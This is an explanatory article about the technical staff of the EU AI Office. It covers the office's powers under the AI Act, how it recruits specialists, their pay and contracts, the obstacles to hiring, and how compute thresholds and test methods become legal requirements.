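# Technical Staff in AI Regulators: Hiring, Work and Capacity

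## Who counts as technical staff in an AI regulator

Technical staff in AI regulators are the engineers, scientists and other specialists whose understanding of AI models informs decisions that companies must obey. They build and run model tests, read the evidence companies hand over, and help lawyers turn what they learn into rules, questions and findings of infringement. The best documented group works in Brussels at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises the most capable AI models. The office gets its tasks and powers from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

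### The AI Act and general-purpose models

The AI Act covers both AI systems and AI models, under different rules. An AI system is a finished application, and its maker's duties depend on what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices and a longer set of high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is a component that can do many tasks and be built into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is its provider.

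Every GPAI provider, large or small, must document certain information about its model for authorities and for firms that build products on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties alongside the heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

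The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The dangers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. According to Marcelin, a model counts as posing systemic risk when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks. These extra duties are the main reason the regulator needs technical staff. Any careful official can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but judging whether it has properly assessed the chance that its model helps someone attack a power grid requires a person who knows how such assessments go wrong.

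The EU has phased in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties of GPAI providers from 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Six days before that, according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law entered into force, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives those dates and adds that a new ban applies from 2 December 2026 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

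The Commission can now demand information from a GPAI provider, demand access to a model to test it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

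Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers over the GPAI rules and entrusts the work to the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus moved an important group of these to the AI Office as well. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, such as a chatbot, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems are excepted, such as products that already fall under EU safety law. The office's specialists must therefore now be able to examine finished applications as well as the models beneath them.

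### The AI Office's units

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Four units deal mainly with research, innovation and uses of AI: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The health unit was added later; Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* counted five units when the office opened in 2024, and gave weather modelling and cancer diagnosis as examples of the societal work. The other two units, Regulation and Compliance (unit A.2 in the Commission's numbering) and AI Safety (unit A.3), handle regulation itself.

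Regulation and Compliance works mostly on rules that apply to everyone. In a vacancy notice for the unit, the European Commission (2025) described its work as preparing implementing laws and guidance, following technical standards, running the secretariat of the AI Board (where the member states sit) and coordinating national authorities. AI Safety works on particular models and the companies that make them. Its staff develop testing protocols, assess models' capabilities and dangers, and check whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice, the voluntary GPAI code of July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance. They also respond to warnings from outside experts, according to another notice by the European Commission (2025).

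Both units combine legal and technical work, and they share enforcement of the GPAI rules. When the office opened, EUbusiness reported that Regulation and Compliance would contribute to investigations and administer sanctions. By August 2025, the Commission's notice for AI Safety included preparing the Commission's decisions to request documents and to investigate possible violations, which is legal work. Regulation and Compliance also has technical experts in its teams. Judging by published profiles, neither unit's head appears to be an engineer. IAPP's *Kilian Gross* describes the head of Regulation and Compliance as a German lawyer by training, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that the head of AI Safety has two decades of experience in digital policy.

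The Lead Scientific Adviser, the senior scientific post, is outside the units. According to the advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser leads the office's scientific approach to GPAI, with particular attention to testing, and stays in close contact with AI Safety. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford.

The AI Office has no separate legal existence. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and references to the office in the Act mean the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A specialist in the AI Safety unit may test a model, find it dangerous and draft the order to its provider, but the Commission adopts the order.

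### Two tests for the role

Two tests identify who does regulatory technical work better than job titles do, since AI agencies employ engineers for many purposes. First, the work requires technical judgement on questions that neither the company's documents nor the legal text can settle, such as whether a test really drew out what a model can do. Second, the work contributes to a decision that binds a company, whether that is a demand for documents, an order to reduce a risk, a fine, or a rule that determines who owes which duties. Contributing is enough because, in the EU at least, no specialist takes such a decision alone.

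The two tests exclude different people in the same office. An engineer in the AI for Societal Good unit, which the European Commission (2025) says develops and deploys AI tools for the public good, uses technical judgement all day, but that work does not feed into binding decisions. A paralegal on an enforcement case gathers evidence, does a preliminary review of it and tracks deadlines. This work feeds directly into binding decisions, but someone else provides the technical judgement.

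### The job in four tasks

The clearest description of the role is in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026), a call for fixed-term staff on the enforcement team. It lists four tasks for a technology specialist, the office's title for its engineers, scientists and other technical experts.

Specialists build and run evaluations. They develop the tools, methods and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) used to measure a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model's capabilities, reach and systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to formally evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must consult the AI Board first.

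Specialists also investigate possible infringements, in case teams with lawyers and sometimes jointly with member states. The call gives legal officers the same task in nearly the same words, so the specialists differ in the expertise they contribute. If a company reports that its model failed every exercise in a test of hacking skill, for example, the specialist asks whether the testers gave the model the right software tools, how many attempts it had, and whether the company tested the version that it sells. The answers have to hold up when the provider challenges them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs these proceedings, gives a provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to preliminary findings and lets it engage outside technical experts to read documents on the Commission's file.

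Monitoring the field is the task least connected to binding decisions. Specialists follow technical developments, the market and emerging risks. Much of what they learn goes into briefings, and some of it leads to questions for companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator needs someone on staff who follows the research to think of asking about the difficulty of monitoring new models.

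The remaining task is dealing with companies, member states, non-EU governments and scientists, and helping to shape the office's procedures. This includes the compliance dialogues. Nothing a specialist says in these meetings binds the company, but the company knows that the Commission has formal powers, and what the specialist learns can determine whether the Commission uses them.

The Commission reads "technical" broadly. Its call lists ten sub-profiles for the role, several of which have little to do with writing software. Besides machine-learning engineers and security researchers, the Commission seeks social scientists who can run experiments and surveys, auditors, forecasters, specialists in computing hardware, and people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biological or nuclear risk. This broad reading is right by the first test, because whether a model's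 answers would help someone make a pathogen is a technical question that a biologist may judge better than a programmer.

### Hard cases

The two tests can give different results for borderline staff, such as a lawyer who has learned to read evaluations. The Regulation and Compliance vacancy was for someone like this, a team leader with a master's degree in law and a record of legal or policy analysis on complex technical issues, who would supervise technical experts as well as legal and policy officers. Such a person can judge whether a set of facts amounts to an infringement, send back a weak draft, and often spot a claim that the evidence does not support. But they cannot vouch for the evaluation itself, so someone else has to notice if the hacking exercise was badly designed. The lawyer passes the second test and fails the first, and a team made up only of such lawyers would have to take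 companies' results on trust.

A research scientist at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, presents the opposite difficulty. According to the Commission's explanation of the GPAI rules, the centre's research would inform what should count as a GPAI model. A scientist who drafts a threshold, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, may never see a case file or meet a company. Yet the threshold can determine which companies have any duties at all, so it may affect more of them than any single investigation. The scientist can recommend a threshold, but the Commission decides whether to adopt it and in what kind of text. The scientist counts as technical staff once the Commission uses the threshold to decide who must comply. Working outside the AI Office makes no difference, because in law the office is the Commission.

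Contractors meet the work part of the definition of technical staff but not the employment part. Someone who red-teams a model for the office, deliberately attacking it to find where its safeguards fail, is doing the first of the specialists' four tasks. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and it can find them through an open call, from among its scientific advisers or by public procurement. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous twelve months. The expert must also keep the company's secrets. Contractors have discretion over how to probe the model, and one who chooses attacks poorly could clear a dangerous model. But they cannot declare an infringement, and they cannot demand access, which requires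 a Commission decision specifying the means and the time limit. The provider may object to the choice of expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

Members of the Scientific Panel are further from counting as technical staff, though their votes carry some legal weight. The panel consists of [60 independent experts](S13) who advise the AI Office and national authorities.

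The European Commission appoints the members of its scientific panel of independent experts for renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of members, 31 if all seats are full, can issue a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk. Such an alert is one of the grounds on which the AI Office may open a formal evaluation. A third of the members, or 20, can back a request that the Commission obtain documents from a company. In both cases the AI Office has two weeks to respond, and it can close the alert or refuse the request. Panel members' technical work therefore feeds into binding decisions, but they are advisers, not staff, and cannot make the regulator act. If the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model, which it can do without a further call, that member then has the contractor's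 role.

Under the second test, the definition excludes a researcher at a safety institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models but cannot compel or fine companies. The researcher may be better at testing than anyone in the cases above, and can decide what to examine and what to warn about, but cannot order a company to share a model. The researcher's findings may influence a regulator, but the regulator must establish the facts for itself before it can bind anyone. The same researcher would meet the definition by taking a job at the AI Office, even if the work were much the same. An early AI Office hiring notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu tried to attract applicants by contrasting the office's power to restrict, recall or withdraw a model with the role of AI bodies that monitor the technology.

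## How the EU AI Office hired its technical staff

The European Commission began hiring technical staff for the AI Office in March 2024, five months before the AI Act entered into force. Euronews reported that two policy units in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, did the office's work under their existing heads until the law's formal adoption. The Commission has since advertised most of its specialist jobs for contract agents, who are fixed-term employees outside the permanent civil service.

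### Hiring rounds, 2024 to 2026

The first call, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, ran from 7 to 27 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). The European Commission planned to hold interviews in late spring and expected recruits to start work in autumn, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024). The plan was to add 80 recruits to 60 existing Commission staff by the end of 2025, according to *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), a guide on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

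In May 2024 the Commission also wrote to the member states asking for 20 seconded national experts, who are staff lent to it by national administrations (Charalambous, 2024). Six places were for technology specialists, seven for legal officers and seven for policy specialists. Candidates had until 25 July to apply through their country's mission to the EU, for a secondment of one year with extensions of up to four.

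The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer. The July round may be the secondment call, since the call closed that month. If so, some of the 27 were on loan from national governments.

The AI Office next sought lawyers and policy officers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) opened a call for each on 12 December, for people with at least three years' experience of EU digital law or policy. In the same announcement, the Commission said the March recruitment of technology specialists was still under way. Applications for those jobs had closed nearly nine months earlier, and any specialists still to be hired would start later than the planned autumn date.

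In 2025 the Commission sought leaders for the new teams. The European Commission (2025) took applications for one of these posts, team leader in Regulation and Compliance, until 2 June. Existing EU officials and people who had passed an EU recruitment competition had priority, and the Commission could hire an outsider only if none of them was the best fit. An outsider would join as a temporary agent, a fixed-term employee who fills an established post.

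The largest call since then dates from July 2026. The European Commission expects to fill about 40 contract-agent jobs on the AI Act enforcement team in 2027, divided among technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but it does not give a number for each. The jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Anyone hired will start at least five months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

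An EU-wide competition for permanent jobs, not specific to the AI Office, opened in September 2026. The Dutch foreign ministry's notice, *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026), invited experts in AI or cybersecurity to enter by 13 October. Candidates sit reasoning tests, a multiple-choice test of their specialist knowledge and a written test. Contract agents already at the AI Office have a reason to enter, because their contracts are time-limited.

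### From application to contract

A machine-learning engineer in Munich who wants one of the 2027 jobs must be an EU citizen with full civic rights, have met any military service obligations and be able to supply character references. She also needs a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The European Commission (2026) puts these at levels C1 and B2 on the European scale in a July 2026 notice for a legal officer, which sets out the procedure for contract agents in more detail than the general call. Native German and good working English would therefore be enough.

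She then makes two applications. To become eligible, she registers in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions. She registers for CAST, the standing selection procedure for contract agents, in function group IV, the graduate level. She also sends the AI Office an expression of interest to show that she is available for this work in particular.

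Applicants do not need to have passed the CAST test, a multiple-choice test taken on a computer, when they apply, but they must pass it before recruitment, however good their interview was. Each time a job falls vacant, the office's recruiters search the stored applications for the best matches. They may invite a candidate to take the test, attend an interview, or do both. Neither invitation commits the Commission to an offer. According to the legal officer notice, a panel conducts the interview in English and possibly in a second EU language, and the Commission notifies only the people it has selected for interview.

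A successful candidate supplies her diplomas and proof of employment, has a medical check and signs a one-year contract. The first nine months are probation. The Commission can then renew the contract up to a total of six years if it judges this to be in the interest of the service. A specialist who started in autumn 2024 will reach that limit in autumn 2030 and have to leave unless another kind of post comes up. Temporary agents in the 2025 team-leader post had a lower limit. Their first contract lasted one to three years and could be extended once, by up to two years.

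### What the office looked for in 2024 and 2026

In March 2024 the Commission described the technology specialist role in one paragraph, saying it wanted research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, hardware specialists and "other technical staff", all with proven technical experience in AI. By July 2026 it had divided the role into ten sub-profiles, and applicants could fit more than one.

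| Sub-profile in 2026 | Expertise wanted | Nearest match in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Training of large models, generative AI, AI agents, language and vision | Research and computer scientists; machine learning |
| AI software engineering | Building complex AI systems, or strong general software engineering with an interest in AI | Software and data engineers with proven AI experience |
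| Sociotechnical work | Experiments, surveys and analysis of AI's effects on society | Ethics and privacy; knowledge of bias and misinformation as an asset |
| AI security | Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security testing, AI-assisted hacking | Cybersecurity |
| AI safety | Model evaluations, red-teaming, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), safeguards | Safety; evaluation, alignment and red-teaming as assets |
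| Technical project management | Running complex AI projects across disciplines | None |
| Audit and compliance | Checking models and systems against legal requirements | Audit experience as an asset |
| Risk areas | Loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | None, apart from misinformation |
| Infrastructure | AI chips, computing for training and use, hardware supply chains | Hardware specialists |
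| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, scenarios, economics, game theory | None, though the job included monitoring the market |

The biggest addition in 2026 is experts on particular dangers. A virologist who follows AI closely fits the 2026 description easily but would have struggled to fit the 2024 one. The Commission also created separate jobs for some skills that had been a bonus. Red-teaming experience, which strengthened an application from, say, a computer scientist in 2024, could be the main reason to hire someone in 2026.

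The formal requirements also became looser. The 2024 call required a master's degree in a relevant field and at least one year's experience in a technical job, according to a summary on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The 2026 call does not specify a degree subject or a minimum number of years of experience for technology specialists, although function group IV still requires at least three years of completed university study. It does set such conditions for legal officers, who need two or three years of relevant work, depending on their degree. The Commission seems to have concluded that years of employment do not reliably indicate skill in such a young field, where someone can be among the best at testing models three years after leaving university.

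### Pay and tax

Contract agents' pay depends on their function group, grade and step within the grade. Fixed rules determine all three from previous experience, so an applicant with a competing offer has little room to negotiate. For the March 2024 call, the summary on the same website gave three examples of monthly pay after tax. A person with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about 4,180 euros. The same person with more than five years' experience would take home about 4,670 euros, or about 6,170 euros if they also had two children under six.

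Having two small children therefore raised a specialist's income about three times as much as the additional years of experience did. This is normal in the EU civil service, where family and expatriation allowances make up a good part of many people's income. These allowances make the job more attractive to experts with families than to the single engineers in their twenties whom AI companies also want to hire.

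RegImpact's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024), a repost of a jobs notice, gives a salary range of about 4,100 to 8,600 euros a month for function group IV as a whole. Staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, so they take home more than they would on the same gross salary from a Belgian employer.

Temporary agents are graded on a different scale, the administrator (AD) grades. The 2025 team-leader notice advertised a range of AD5 to AD12, but outsiders would enter at AD5 unless a recent or planned competition in the field set another level. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 on grounds that included labour-market conditions, and AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. It wanted at least five years' legal experience for this job, four of them leading or coordinating a team.

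The lead scientific adviser has a much higher grade, AD13. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2024) puts the basic salary at about 13,500 to 15,000 euros a month, or 162,000 to 180,000 euros a year, before allowances.

### Moves from industry and back

Transformer lists Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, among the publicly named early staff of the AI Safety unit. He was the first to join. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The office needs people with such backgrounds because few others have seen how a leading company tests a model. But these recruits may own shares in a company they will supervise, have friends there, or hope to return.

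On conflicts of interest, the contract-agent calls state only that the job is subject to rules. Those rules are in the EU's Staff Regulations, whose rules of conduct also cover contract and temporary staff. Candidates must declare any actual or potential conflict before they are hired. People who leave must tell their institution about any job they intend to take up within two years. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests.

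These exit rules matter more for contract agents than for career officials, because everyone on a six-year contract will eventually need another employer. For a specialist who has spent six years examining AI companies' models, many of the best jobs are at those companies. Enforcing the rules strictly would protect the Commission's cases but also make the job riskier to accept.

The Commission was more explicit about independence with the scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), the Croatian version of the vacancy notice, requires the successful candidate to sign a declaration before taking up the post, promising to act independently and to disclose any interest that might compromise that independence. Candidates who reach the final interview sign a similar declaration. The adviser also needs a security clearance,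 and until it is granted may not see EU documents classified as confidential or higher, or attend meetings about them. Experience of building large frontier systems in industry is listed as an advantage in the same notice. None of the staff calls sets a period for checking employees' past ties to providers, although a twelve-month period applies to outside evaluators.

### The two posts that stayed empty

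When the AI Office opened, the Commission had filled all the office's senior posts except the two closest to the testing of models, the head of AI Safety and the lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reports that the Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, already one of its directors, to lead the office, and Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, to lead Regulation and Compliance. Agence Europe expected no announcement about the vacant posts before the summer.

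The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for about eighteen months. In December 2025, Bertuzzi reported that Matthieu Delescluse had been appointed to the post. By then, the unit had hired its first specialists and the GPAI duties had taken effect. Bertuzzi also reported that a recent departure would lead to further changes in the office's leadership.

The post of lead scientific adviser took longer to fill. The Commission first looked for a candidate among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable AI scientist. They also argued that the choice would affect every later hire, because good scientists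 want to work under someone they respect. They pointed to the United States, whose safety institute had made the prominent researcher Paul Christiano its head of AI safety within months.

Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* that the Commission's internal search for a lead scientific adviser had found nobody suitable by October 2024, and that the Commission had decided to admit outsiders. He also reported that internal politics had initially delayed the post. Applications were open from 15 November to 13 December (European Commission, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

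Candidates had to be EU citizens with at least 15 years' professional experience after their degree, although a completed doctorate could count for up to three of those years. The Commission also looked for a doctorate or equivalent, ten years' work in AI or a related field, and a strong publication record. The 15-year rule alone excluded many researchers who had become known during the rise of large language models. The contract was for four years and could be extended by two.

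In May 2025 the Commission was still looking for a lead scientific adviser on AI, although a senior official told Kroet, in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, that "dozens" of people had applied. The Commission also said it would prefer a European. Kroet explains that nationality was delicate because in 2023 the Commission had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after protests from politicians including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission had pointed out then that EU rules allow the institutions to employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but it did not use that freedom for the adviser's post.

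News that Alessandro Abate had been appointed Lead Scientific Advisor came in July 2026, about nineteen months after applications closed. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes a professor of verification and control who studies how to establish that systems with partly random behaviour will work as they should. Abate had joined the Scientific Panel the month before, and ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, lists the professor as representing Italy on it. The Commission had therefore found a qualified EU citizen at a British university.

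### Is pay what limits hiring?

The most common explanation for the office's difficulties is money. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector but could not compete with those in AI. Petropoulos and Reddel made a similar point about the adviser, who could earn a six- or seven-figure sum at a leading company. As an argument that pay is the main limit, this needs four premises:

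1. People who can do the work can earn far more elsewhere.
2. The Commission cannot raise its offers enough to compete.
3. Many of them refuse the office, or never apply, because of the difference.
4. The jobs would remain hard to fill even if the Commission removed the other obstacles.

Some of the people the office wants could earn much more at AI companies. Transformer found salaries of between 55,000 and 120,000 dollars a year in the office's recent notices, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily receive seven-figure packages. The lower EU tax narrows the difference only slightly. But the comparison fits a machine-learning engineer who has trained frontier models much better than it fits the rest of the 2026 list. A social scientist, an auditor or a specialist in nuclear risk rarely has such an offer from an AI company, and Transformer calls the office's pay decent by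 academic standards.

The Commission has little room to pay more. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales prevent the Commission from attracting people from the private sector. The rules for temporary agents let it consider the labour market, but only to raise a recruit by one or two grades.

The argument is weakest in showing that candidates refuse jobs because of pay. That would require a count of declined offers and the reasons for them, which neither Transformer nor the Commission's notices provide. The public record contains examples on both sides. The office hired someone from Google, and dozens of people applied to be scientific adviser, though the number of applicants does not show how many were good enough. None of this evidence covers people who never applied because of the salary, so pay could still matter a great deal.

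Slowness is the best documented obstacle to hiring apart from pay. The Commission's announcements show that its March 2024 recruitment was still running in December. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. They had applied knowing roughly what the job paid, so the salary had not put them off. The institute donates to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses, and campaigns for strong AI regulation, so Uuk has a view on how large the office should be. Long waits also do more harm in AI than in most fields, because the best candidates are the most likely to get other offers in the meantime.

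The citizenship rule limits the pool of candidates at any salary. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that there are few AI experts of European nationality and that the most sought-after often move to the United States. Many of those who stay prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. Pal's account partly supports the pay argument, because higher pay is one of the reasons these experts leave Europe. Better salaries might bring some of them back, but Canadian or Indian researchers without European citizenship would still be ineligible.

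The effect of national balance on hiring is harder to assess. Transformer reports that pressure to spread jobs across the 27 member states has slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any hard rule existed but suspected an unspoken political wish for a mix of nationalities. The 2026 legal officer notice is consistent with this. It encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but states that no job is reserved for any nationality. Such encouragement could delay a decision between two good candidates, but it is unlikely to explain the shortage of good candidates.

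The short contracts deserve more attention. Someone who leaves a permanent job in Munich for Brussels gets a one-year contract, with nine months of probation, and cannot stay beyond six years. The family allowances help parents accept a lower salary, but parents are also likely to worry about moving their children to another country for a job that may end after a year. The Commission could lengthen the first contract without changing the pay scales.

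The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the natural comparison for the EU AI Office. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. According to Transformer, it can pay more than normal civil-service rates. For many technical roles it can take applicants of nearly all nationalities. Its founders also kept it free of much of the government's usual bureaucracy. It recruited quickly. Petropoulos and Reddel write that in less than three months it had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. Its hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

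All this is consistent with the pay argument, but also with nearly every other explanation, because the institute differs from the AI Office in pay, nationality rules, speed and location at the same time. It also started with more money, 100 million pounds against the AI Office's 46.5 million euros, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations. The institute enforces no law, so its researchers can concentrate on models, whereas a specialist in Brussels also has to help build cases that survive a legal challenge. Some scientists will prefer the research whatever the salary. The British example does show that a government can hire from the leading companies, probably without matching their seven-figure packages.

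People who moved between the two bodies provide slightly better evidence. At least two members of the AI Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer cites. They had already completed the EU's hiring procedure and met its citizenship rule, so neither obstacle can explain why they left. They may have left for better pay, London, a more secure contract or more interesting research. Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, from the institute to Brussels. Three known moves are too few to show which of these reasons mattered most.

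On this evidence, pay probably keeps many engineers at the leading AI companies from joining the office, while the Commission's slow procedure loses candidates who would have accepted the pay. The delay is easier to fix, because the Commission could make offers within two months of the application deadline without changing the salary tables or the citizenship rule. Faster offers would also show how many of the remaining refusals were about money.

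## Turning test methods and risk assessments into legal requirements

Independent experts wrote the first draft of the Code of Practice, which appeared in November 2024, when the AI Office was still filling the technology specialist jobs it had advertised in March. The office's staff have had a larger part in writing guidelines and templates, and they now have to apply all of these texts to companies that may dispute what the words mean.

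### Which texts bind companies

The AI Act states most technical duties in a sentence or two. Article 55, for example, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any protocol or tool. The Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments adopted it. Parliament and the Council can change it only by passing another law, as they did with the Digital Omnibus.

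The Act lets the Commission make some binding rules without a new law. It can use delegated acts to change certain technical details, such as the amount of computing power at which the law presumes systemic risk. It uses implementing acts to set procedures, such as the 21 days a provider has to answer preliminary findings. Outsiders can comment on the drafts. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to draft rules for cases about AI systems.

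In its guidelines, the Commission explains how it reads the law. The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. A provider can still argue for a different reading before the EU courts, whose interpretation is final.

Companies choose whether to sign a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, the Transparency and Copyright chapters offer every GPAI provider a way to show compliance with Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter offers the few companies that fall under Article 55 a way to show compliance with that article. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office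 Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission places more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more information requests and must supply more detail. Meta, the best-known provider that has not signed, has the same duties under the Act as signatories such as Anthropic and Google.

Templates are standard forms. For one due in 2025, the European Commission planned discussions with member states and the European Parliament before adoption.

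| Instrument | Example | Legal weight | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | Duty to evaluate models with systemic risk | Binding | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt |
| Delegated act | A change to the compute threshold | Binding | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Implementing act | Procedure for investigations | Binding | Commission, with a committee of member states |
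| Guidelines | Who counts as a GPAI provider | Not binding, but guide enforcement | Commission, with expert advice |
| Code of practice | How to test a model | Voluntary; helps to show compliance | Independent chairs, with support from the AI Office |
| Template | Form for a rights impact assessment | Compulsory for the organisations concerned, once final | AI Office, with the EU's rights agency |

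Technical staff have the most influence over guidelines and templates, because these depend on definitions and numbers that few lawyers could supply. For the 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the Joint Research Centre set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models and assessing systemic risk. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the AI Board gave its input on 30 June 2025, less than three weeks before publication.

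### The compute threshold

Training compute is the number of basic calculations, called floating-point operations, that a developer's computers perform to train a model. When the total exceeds 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, the Act presumes that the model has the kind of capabilities that bring systemic risk. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

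Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters after comparing the prediction with the real text takes about four more.

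Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is more than three times the threshold, so the model's provider must notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

A specialist can check such a figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer of the larger model used 16,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training would take about 65 days. If the company's electricity bills or internal schedules point to six months of training on the same chips, either its estimate is too low by a factor of nearly three or the chips stood idle much of the time. Checks like this matter because the figures come from the companies. An open letter that Uuk summarised in November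 2026 urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute.

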